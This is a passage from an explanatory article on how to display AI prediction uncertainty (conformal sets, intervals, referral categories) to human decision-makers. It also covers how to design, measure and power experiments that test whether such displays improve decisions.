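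The sets contained the right label for 90 percent of the hard distorted images, while the top ten contained it for only 60 percent of those with smaller sets and 20 percent of those with larger ones. Jessica Hullman, one of the researchers, wrote in a blog post that they would ideally have tested sets that fell short of their promised coverage. Coverage held up so well that they would have had to pick unusual images to make it fail. The results therefore apply mainly when sets keep working after other displays fail, which a designer can't easily know in advance.

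When people with a set chose the wrong label for an ordinary image, the right one was in the set about 60 percent of the time. People took slightly longer with sets or ten answers than with one answer or none. Like the loan specialists, they overvalued the help. They would have paid an average of $1.78 to use sets again for another 16 images, although the sets had raised the expected bonus by only about $1.

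Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, report a more favourable result from a preregistered randomised trial. Participants named objects in awkward photos, identified the emotion in Reddit comments, or classified names in Wikipedia sentences. They chose from 10 or 20 labels, after 20 practice examples. One group had no help, a second always saw the model's top three answers, and a third saw conformal sets with about the same coverage as the top three. In all three tasks, people were significantly more accurate with the conformal sets than with the top three answers. They weren't always faster with the sets than with no help.

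The conformal sets were shorter, with averages of 1.7, 2.5 and 1.8 answers, and their length showed how sure the model was. Participants saw no percentages, so those who always got three answers had no sign of the model's uncertainty. In the image-labelling experiment, the competing displays included percentages, which may partly explain why the sets added less. Neither experiment tested a decision with only two possible answers.

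*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) found that giving people sets could also lead to unfair differences between groups, and that making the sets equally long for each group reduced these differences more than making coverage equal. If a model's predictions are less accurate for one group, that group's sets must be longer to reach the same coverage, and longer sets are harder to use.

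### Accept, reject or either

For a yes-or-no decision, a set can contain only "accept", only "reject", or both. With the cut-off from the photo example, the set includes any answer with a probability of at least 40 percent. An item with a 70 percent chance of deserving acceptance gets only "accept". An item with a chance between 40 and 60 percent gets both, which amounts to telling the user to refer it.

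A more accurate model can produce an empty set of answers. If its cut-off is 0.30, an answer needs a probability of at least 0.70 to be included, so when the two answers have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, neither qualifies. The designer should show this as "unsure" too, because a blank screen would look like a fault.

The coverage figure is easy to misread in such a system because "either" always contains the right answer. If half of the items get "either", the sets reach 80 percent coverage even if the single answers are right only 60 percent of the time. A user who sees a plain "accept" from a system with "80 percent coverage" may trust it far too much. The designer should report how often the single answers are right.

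Coverage also doesn't depend on the loss from a check. In the earlier example, each mistake had a loss of 1 and each check a loss of 0.3, so the user should refer any item with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. With the set above, the user refers only items between 0.4 and 0.6. An item at 0.65 gets "accept", although the expected loss from accepting it, 0.35, is higher than the loss from checking it. A user who can't refer items might treat "either" as a reason to reject, the same shortcut people use with an interval that crosses the threshold.

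Some systems already have three categories. Dreyfuss and Hoong mention software from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy mortgages from US lenders. The software sorts loan applications into groups such as "Approve/Eligible", "Refer" and "Ineligible".

### Who handles the unsure cases?

Referral can make a weak model look strong. *Psychosis Prognosis Predictor* (van Opstal, Kia and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that predicts whether patients with a first episode of psychosis will recover from most of their symptoms. The model combines the predicted probability with an estimate of its uncertainty. Even a predicted chance of 100 percent can fall to 60 percent if the uncertainty is very high. The model then puts each patient into one of seven categories, from "definite no-remission" through "unsure" to "definite remission".

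The table shows the results for predictions four weeks ahead, based on data from the first visit and a week later.

| Predictions the clinician uses | Share of patients | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 100% | 69% |
| All except the middle "unsure" category | 90% | 73% |
| Only "probable" and "definite" | 53% | 87% |
| Only "definite" | 18% | 97% |

The accuracy rises because the model leaves the hard cases undecided. If it is right about 69 percent of all patients and 87 percent of the 53 percent it decides, it is right about only half of the other 47 percent, who still need a decision. This figure is approximate because adjusting for uncertainty may also have changed some predictions.

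Van Opstal and colleagues suggest that clinicians could ignore the model in these cases and seek a second opinion or more information. They did not test this with clinicians. If clinicians were right about 60 percent of the patients the model leaves undecided, overall accuracy would be about 74 percent, well below the 87 percent in the table. If clinicians did no better than the model, accuracy would stay at 69 percent, and they would have spent time on almost half of the patients without improving it.

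The same problem is worse for someone who reviews borderline cases, because the system has often already referred those cases to that person. Marking an item scored 52 as "unsure" gives the reviewer little information. The mark is useful only if the reviewer can send the item on, such as to a laboratory or a more experienced colleague, and if the screen shows which items to send first.

A designer also has to decide whether to show the system's best guess when it is unsure. The image-labelling experiment suggests hiding it may be better. On the hard distorted images, people who saw only the top answer scored about 7 points lower than people with no AI on one group of images and 11 points lower on the other. Seeing a wrong answer probably stopped some of them from looking for the right one. But the top answer on those images was almost always wrong, while a guess based on a score of 52 is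 usually right slightly more often than chance. Hiding that guess from a reviewer with no outside knowledge could do harm.

*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the person answers first and the AI then revises the response by adding or removing answers. The AI should rarely remove a correct answer that the person proposed, and should usually add the correct answer when the person missed it. To meet these two targets, the method uses one cut-off for answers the person proposed and another for the rest. If a reviewer chose "accept", the AI could leave that alone or add "reject", which would flag the item for another look. Noorani and colleagues found that the resulting sets could be shorter than those of the person or the AI alone, or contain the right answer more often. They did not measure whether people then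 made better final decisions.

### Training users

Training could in principle teach people to give the AI the right weight, whereas coarsening works around their error. In their review of earlier research, Dreyfuss and Hoong report that training people to reason better about evidence has mostly failed unless it was extensive, such as a whole statistics course, and that the benefits have tended to stay within the subject taught. Shorter training against particular biases has sometimes worked, but a designer has to know which bias to target.

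Their own experiment shows how little a briefing may achieve. Before using the AI, the specialists made ten practice decisions and learned how well they had done. They were also told how accurate the AI was, how to interpret its estimates, and that it had access to every detail in the application. They could reopen this information at any time. Even so, they were right 70 percent of the time with the full estimate, but would have been right 82 percent of the time if they had always followed it. Every specialist received the briefing, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

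Training may work better if it targets people's beliefs about their own knowledge. Specialists who thought they had relatively little information beyond the AI's gained 7.4 points from the message at 50 compared with no AI, while those who thought they had more gained 4.2. These beliefs weren't randomly assigned, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But a trainer could give reviewers old cases with known results and show them how often they were right when they overruled the system. Reviewers who did no better than chance would learn to overrule it less often, while those who caught real errors would learn which kinds of case deserve a closer look.

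## How to test whether an interval helps

Before testing an interval with people, a designer should check it on past cases with known true scores, because the test is wasted if the interval is wrong.

### Coverage among borderline cases

Suppose a designer has 1,000 such cases, each with a 90 percent interval. In 900 of them, the predicted score is far from the threshold, and 93 percent of the intervals contain the true score. The other 100 are borderline, and only 63 percent of their intervals contain the true score. Overall coverage is (837 + 63) / 1,000, or 90 percent, which matches the stated level. But a reviewer who handles only the borderline cases sees intervals that miss the true score 37 percent of the time.

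The designer should select borderline cases by their predicted scores, not their true ones, because the predicted score determines which cases reach the reviewer. A hundred cases are enough to reveal a failure this large, since the margin of error around 63 percent is about 9 points. Measuring coverage near 90 percent to within 3 points takes about 400.

Researchers usually check a model in fixed bins of predicted values, but Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PICPIs*, point out that these may not line up with the threshold. They look instead for ranges of predictions that pass a test. For example, among cases that the model gives a 40 to 60 percent chance of deserving acceptance, the share that do deserve it should also be between 40 and 60 percent. To rule out luck, the observed share must lie inside the range by a margin of

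2 × √(log(K² / δ) / n).

Here n is the number of cases in the range, K is the number of steps on the probability scale, and δ is the chance of wrongly passing any range. With 20 steps and a δ of 0.1, the range from 40 to 60 percent needs at least 3,300 cases to pass. Few designers have that many borderline cases, so most will have to accept a weaker guarantee. The test also checks averages, so a range can pass even if the intervals often miss individual scores.

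Testing whether an interval helps requires the true answers. Marusich and colleagues used them to verify the uncertainty they showed people, and write that their method would be "reckless and naive" without them. A team that uses the method on new cases, where the answers aren't known yet, first has to verify it on old cases where they are.

### When borderline coverage fails

A common cause is using the same half-width for every case. *Uncertainty calibration for latent-variable regression models* (2025) notes that this makes intervals too wide where the model is accurate and too narrow where it isn't. The designer can instead set the half-width from past borderline cases alone. If an interval of ± 5 covers 63 percent of them and the errors follow a bell curve, 90 percent coverage needs about ± 9. The interval would then cross the threshold for every item that scores between 41 and 59.

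The scores may also be wrong near the threshold. *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* (van der Laan and Alaa, 2024) describes a method that first corrects the scores and then builds intervals with the stated coverage among cases with the same corrected score. The correction can move some cases across the threshold, so the designer has to repeat any earlier accuracy tests.

The designer should test either repair on a fresh set of cases. If there are too few borderline cases to fix the interval, the designer should leave it off the screen, because an interval labeled "90 percent" with 63 percent coverage would mislead the people who read it most carefully.

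### What to compare

Three groups of people should judge the same kinds of cases: one without the model, one with its point prediction, and one with the prediction and an interval. The designer should also work out how well the model would do alone, which requires no participants. If one kind of mistake is worse than the other, the designer should choose the cut-off for the model alone to account for how much worse it is.

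The effect of an interval is the difference in results between people who see it and people who see only the point prediction. Comparing the interval group with people who had no model would also count the benefit of the prediction. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked people to find the missing panel in visual patterns. People solved 24.6 percent of the puzzles alone and between 53.5 and 60.5 percent with an AI's answer, shown either by itself or with an explanation, a heatmap or probabilities. The AI alone was right on 60 percent. The four displays did not differ significantly from each other, although each would look very successful if compared only with people working alone.

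Comparing people's decisions with those of the model alone shows whether a person should be making the decision at all. An interval could improve people's decisions and still leave them worse than the model's. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

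It is safest to show each person only one type of display, because someone who has seen 30 intervals may keep imagining them when the screen shows only a score.

### Costs and cases

Researchers need to tell participants how bad each kind of mistake is and score their decisions by the same rule. Suppose participants earn the same bonus for every correct decision, but the researchers count a false accept as three times as bad as a false reject. Someone who accepts an item with a 60 percent chance of being above the threshold maximizes their expected bonus, but the researchers would score this as a poor decision because their rule favors accepting only when the chance is above 75 percent.

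Participants also need enough information to work out the best decision. They should know what the interval covers, what its percentage means and roughly how often cases deserve acceptance. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) reviewed 46 studies of decisions made with AI. Of the 39 that concluded that people decided badly, only 10 had given participants enough information to decide well in at least one version of the task. In the other 29, participants may have been solving a different problem from the one the researchers scored.

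The test must include cases the model gets wrong, which the wine experiment did not. A random sample of past borderline cases will contain them at a realistic rate. If the designer adds extra ones to learn more about such errors, the designer needs to reweight the results to match the real rate and tell participants how accurate the model is on the cases they will see. Reviewers who normally have information the model lacks, such as notes from a phone call, should have it in the test too.

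Results for right and wrong predictions belong in separate columns. Cohen and colleagues also gave people logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and again chose them so that the AI was right on six out of ten:

| | Prediction only | Prediction with probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 62.5% | 55.0% |
| Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | 27.5% | 35.0% |
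| All questions | 48.5% | 47.0% |

The bottom row suggests that the probabilities had almost no effect. The rows above it suggest that people became warier, which helped when the AI was wrong and hurt when it was right. With only 20 people in each group, chance could explain both changes. But if the changes are real, the same display would be useful with a less accurate AI and harmful with a more accurate one.

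### What an ideal user would gain

Before recruiting anyone, the designer should calculate how much the interval could help a person who used it perfectly. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, explain how. They imagine an ideal user who knows the costs, knows how often each outcome follows each display, and always chooses the option with the lowest expected loss. The most an interval can save is

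ideal user's loss with the point prediction − ideal user's loss with the interval.

Wu and colleagues work through a decision about salting a parking lot. The loss is 10 for salting when it doesn't freeze and 100 for not salting when it does. The forecast is always 5°C, but its standard deviation is equally likely to be 2, 3, 4 or 5 degrees. The chance of freezing is therefore 0.6, 4.8, 10.6 or 15.9 percent, and salting is the better choice above about 9 percent. An ideal user who sees only "5°C" knows that it freezes on about 8 percent of nights and never salts, for an average loss of 7.96. An ideal user who also sees an interval salts when the standard deviation is 4 or 5, for an average loss of 5.69, so the interval can reduce the average loss by at most 2.27 per night.

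The calculation also shows whether participants have a reason to look at the interval. If people in this experiment earned a dollar per night minus a cent for each point lost, the ideal user would earn 92.0 cents without the interval and 94.3 cents with it, and many participants would not study a chart for an extra 2.3 cents.

The designer can use these figures to interpret a null result. For the precise and rough items that both score 52, when a false accept is three times as bad as a false reject, the ideal user loses 0.71 per item with the score alone and 0.53 with the interval. If real people lose 0.71 with both displays, the interval contained useful information that they did not use, so a better display or some training might help. When both mistakes are equally bad, the ideal user loses 0.29 with either display, so no display of the interval could help someone who already uses the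 score well. The designer could have learned this without an experiment.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information in the same way and notes that people may misinterpret a signal or give it too much or too little weight. To find out which happened, researchers can ask participants for both a decision and the probability that each item is above the threshold. Someone who says 70 percent for both the precise and the rough item isn't taking the interval into account. If they say 84 and 58 percent but accept both items, they have understood the interval but are applying the wrong cut-off, as many of the road-salting students did.

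It is often impossible to separate these problems by looking at decisions alone. Wu and colleagues try to do so by looking at what happened each time people chose an action and working out what the best response would have been. Suppose people understand the salting intervals perfectly but salt only when the standard deviation is 5. They lose 6.09 instead of 5.69. Because they treat nights with a standard deviation of 2, 3 and 4 alike, anyone using this method would conclude that they couldn't tell those nights apart, when their only mistake was the cut-off. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the method is of limited use when people have only two options, and suggest asking people directly what they believe.

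### When users have their own information

If reviewers know things the model doesn't, the ideal user combines that knowledge with the model's output. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) simplifies this to a choice between the person's first answer and the AI's. The minimum standard is the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or always following the person. The best possible result comes from choosing the more reliable answer in each case.

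Suppose the people in a test disagree with a system on 100 items. On 50 of them, the interval is narrow and the system is right 80 percent of the time. On the other 50, the interval is wide and the people are right 70 percent of the time. They follow the system on 35 of the items with narrow intervals and 25 of those with wide ones.

| Policy | Correct out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Always follow the person | 45 |
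| Always follow the system | 55 |
| What people did | 56 |
| Follow the system on 60 items, chosen as well as possible | 71 |
| Follow the system on the narrow items only | 75 |

People got 19 fewer items right than they could have. Only 4 of these were lost because people followed the system on 60 items instead of 50, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The other 15 are discrimination loss, which comes from following the system on the wrong items. A warning to trust the system less would address only the reliance loss.

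Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments in this way. In one, Bansal and colleagues had found that adding explanations to an AI's answers to LSAT questions did not significantly improve decisions, and they suspected overreliance. Guo and colleagues found that people did rely on the AI too much, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. In Lai and Tan's experiment on deceptive hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even a perfect combination of the two would barely have beaten the AI alone, so the experiment could hardly have shown people and AI doing better together, whatever the display.

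The 2025 paper by Guo and colleagues adds a check on whether people already use a piece of information. The researcher predicts outcomes from people's decisions alone, then from the decisions and the information together, and compares how well an ideal user would do with each. If people accept every item scored 52, their decisions don't depend on which items are precise, and adding the interval reduces the ideal user's loss from 0.71 to 0.53. If they accept only the precise items, adding the interval doesn't reduce the loss. A small reduction can therefore mean either that the interval is uninformative or that people already use it, so the designer also needs the earlier calculation of the interval's value.

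These benchmarks can be too optimistic. If every case in the data is unique, a flexible model can memorise the answers, and the "ideal user" will seem to know things nobody could know. Guo and colleagues also calculate a more cautious figure by grouping similar cases. For borderline scores, the designer can group past cases by score and interval width, then check the result on separate cases.

### The measures

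To measure how people respond to advice, researchers need their answers from before they see it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that 20 asked for a first answer, showed the advice and then let people change their answer. This differs from normal practice, where most reviewers see the score immediately, and committing to an answer first may make people think harder. A designer could run the main comparison without a first answer and collect first answers from a smaller group to study how people change them after seeing the advice.

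Suppose a group makes 100 decisions and the system's advice is right on 60 of them. On those 60, people's first answers are right 35 times and wrong 25 times, and after seeing the advice they switch to it on 15 of the 25 they had wrong. On the other 40, their first answers are right 22 times and wrong 18 times, and they switch to the wrong advice on 8 of the 22 they had right. In the table, q is the chance that an item's true score is above the threshold, and C_FA and C_FR are the costs of a false accept and a false reject.

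| Measure | Formula | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected loss | average of (1 − q) × C_FA for accepted items and q × C_FR for rejected ones | accepting the rough item: 0.42 × 3 = 1.26 |
| Accuracy | correct decisions / all decisions | 64 / 100 = 64% |
| Switching to right advice | switches / cases where the person was wrong and the advice right | 15 / 25 = 60% |
| Switching to wrong advice | switches / cases where the person was right and the advice wrong | 8 / 22 = 36% |
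| Calibration gap | sum over confidence levels of (share of decisions) × \|stated confidence − share correct\| | 14 points |
| Time | median seconds per decision | 15 seconds |

A calibration gap of 14 points would arise if people were 60 percent confident in 40 decisions and right on 24 of them, and 90 percent confident in another 60 and right on 40. The first set has no gap and the second has a gap of 23 points, so the average across all 100 decisions is 14. Researchers have to ask for confidence as a percentage to calculate this.

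Expected loss should be the main measure whenever one of the two mistakes does more harm than the other, because the more accurate policy can then have the higher expected loss, as with the precise and rough items. Using expected loss also removes luck from the results, as in the road-salting experiments.

### Why agreement, trust and confidence are not enough

Suppose a new display makes the same people switch to right advice 20 times instead of 15, and to wrong advice 13 times instead of 8. They now agree with the system on 86 decisions instead of 76, but they still get 64 right. A designer who measured only agreement would report an improvement. McGrath and colleagues' apartment study suggested that people may even agree more with a prediction that looks very uncertain. Yet 8 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review reported how often people agreed with the AI, and 8 reported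 how often they switched to its answer, though neither measure takes into account whether the AI was right.

Trust ratings have a similar problem, since people can trust a system just because it agrees with them. In Cohen and colleagues' study using LSAT questions, people who saw probabilities rated their trust at 4.00 out of 5 and got 47.0 percent right. People who saw explanations written by experts rated their trust at 3.80 and got 55.5 percent right. Neither difference was significant, but the ratings would have been a poor basis for choosing between the displays.

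Confidence can also rise without any gain in accuracy. In another of their experiments, 27 people tried to solve puzzles in three steps. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0 to 49.8 percent and hardly changed their confidence. Seeing an explanation as well raised their confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 but not their accuracy, which was 48.8 percent.

### How many people to test

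Suppose people make the right decision 75 percent of the time with the point prediction, and the designer wants to detect a rise to 80 percent. The usual standard is an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise of that size (the power) and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. If p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, the number of independent decisions needed in each group is

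(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

This comes to 7.85 × 0.3475 / 0.0025, or about 1,090.

Decisions by the same person are not independent, because some people are better at the task than others. If each person makes m decisions and the correlation between them is r, the designer has to multiply the required number of decisions by 1 + (m − 1) × r. With 30 decisions per person and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 2.45. Each group then needs about 2,670 decisions, or 89 people, so the three groups need about 267 people.

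Asking each person for more decisions reduces the number of people needed only up to a point. With 60 decisions each, the study still needs 72 people per group, and no number of decisions would bring that below about 55. Detecting a smaller effect would take many more people: about 580 per group for a rise from 75 to 77 percent.

The formula allows for differences between people but not between cases. If everyone judges the same 30 cases, the result may depend on a few unusual ones. This happened in the skin-cancer experiment, where two photographs accounted for most of the wrong advice that people could have resisted. Drawing each person's cases at random from a larger set reduces this risk.

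### What a null result means

Even a study of this size would miss a real rise of 5 points one time in five, and smaller studies would miss it far more often. Cohen and colleagues' LSAT experiment had 20 people per group, and each person answered 10 questions. Accuracy was 1.5 points lower with probabilities than with the prediction alone. If the correlation between a person's answers were 0.05, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would run from about −13 to +10 points, so the data are consistent with a large benefit or a large harm. Raees and Papangelis include showing an AI's uncertainty among the methods with "no effect" on appropriate reliance, but they cite only one study for this.

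A designer who wants to conclude that an interval doesn't help should first choose the smallest gain worth having, say 4 points. The conclusion is justified if the whole confidence interval for the difference is below that gain. With 89 people per group and no observed difference, the confidence interval would run from about −3.6 to +3.6 points, which narrowly rules out a gain of 4 points but not one of 2.

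### After launch

Testing should continue after launch, because people may behave differently once the novelty wears off and the queue grows. This is difficult because a reviewer's decision often determines whether anyone learns the true answer. For example, a lender that rejects an applicant doesn't find out whether that person would have repaid the loan.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows that a comparison is still possible if the system randomly chooses which cases come with AI advice. The same method works for an interval. The share of a bank's applicants who are good but rejected equals the share who are good minus the share who are good and accepted. The bank doesn't know the total share who are good, but random assignment should make it about the same with and without the interval, so it cancels out when the bank subtracts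 one error rate from the other.

For example, the bank might see these results:

| Per 1,000 applicants | Without interval | With interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted and repaid | 480 | 465 |
| Accepted and defaulted | 120 | 95 |

For every 1,000 applicants, the bank accepts 25 fewer bad ones and 15 fewer good ones with the interval, so it makes 10 fewer mistakes. If a false accept is three times as bad as a false reject, the total loss falls by 75 − 15, or 60. The bank can calculate both figures without knowing how many of the rejected applicants would have repaid.

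The method assumes that the display affects the outcome only through the decision. This would not hold if reviewers told applicants about their intervals and applicants then behaved differently. Reviewers might also carry habits from cases with an interval to cases without one. Assigning displays by reviewer instead of by case would reduce this problem but require more reviewers.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the decision-makers were expert judges and the algorithm gave a recommendation rather than an interval. The judges saw the recommendation in about half of roughly 1,900 cases, chosen at random. Seeing it made them agree with the algorithm 5.6 percentage points more often but did not significantly change their error rate. The algorithm alone tended to do worse than the judges, so more agreement was not a sign of success.

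An interval may be failing after launch if decisions become slower but no more accurate. Median time per case is easy to record, and the randomised comparison shows whether expected loss has fallen enough to justify the delay. If it hasn't, the designer can show the interval only on request or remove it.

Another warning is a rise in rejections of items whose intervals cross the threshold, compared with items that have the same scores but no visible interval. If a false accept is much worse than a false reject, more rejections may be the right result. If both mistakes are equally bad, rejecting more items scored 52 means people are treating the crossing as a reason to reject. Showing a narrower interval or a plain probability may stop this.

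Users may also ignore the interval. If so, they will accept precise and rough items with the same score equally often, and refer them equally often. This is a problem only if an ideal user would treat the two differently, because otherwise the interval can't help.

The designer also has to keep checking coverage, because applicants and instruments change. Coverage measured only on accepted items can be misleading, since reviewers may have rejected the items that looked most doubtful. Where a full check exists, the designer could run it on a small random sample of rejected borderline items to measure coverage among them too. A lender could get similar information by approving a few small loans at random among applicants it would otherwise have narrowly refused.
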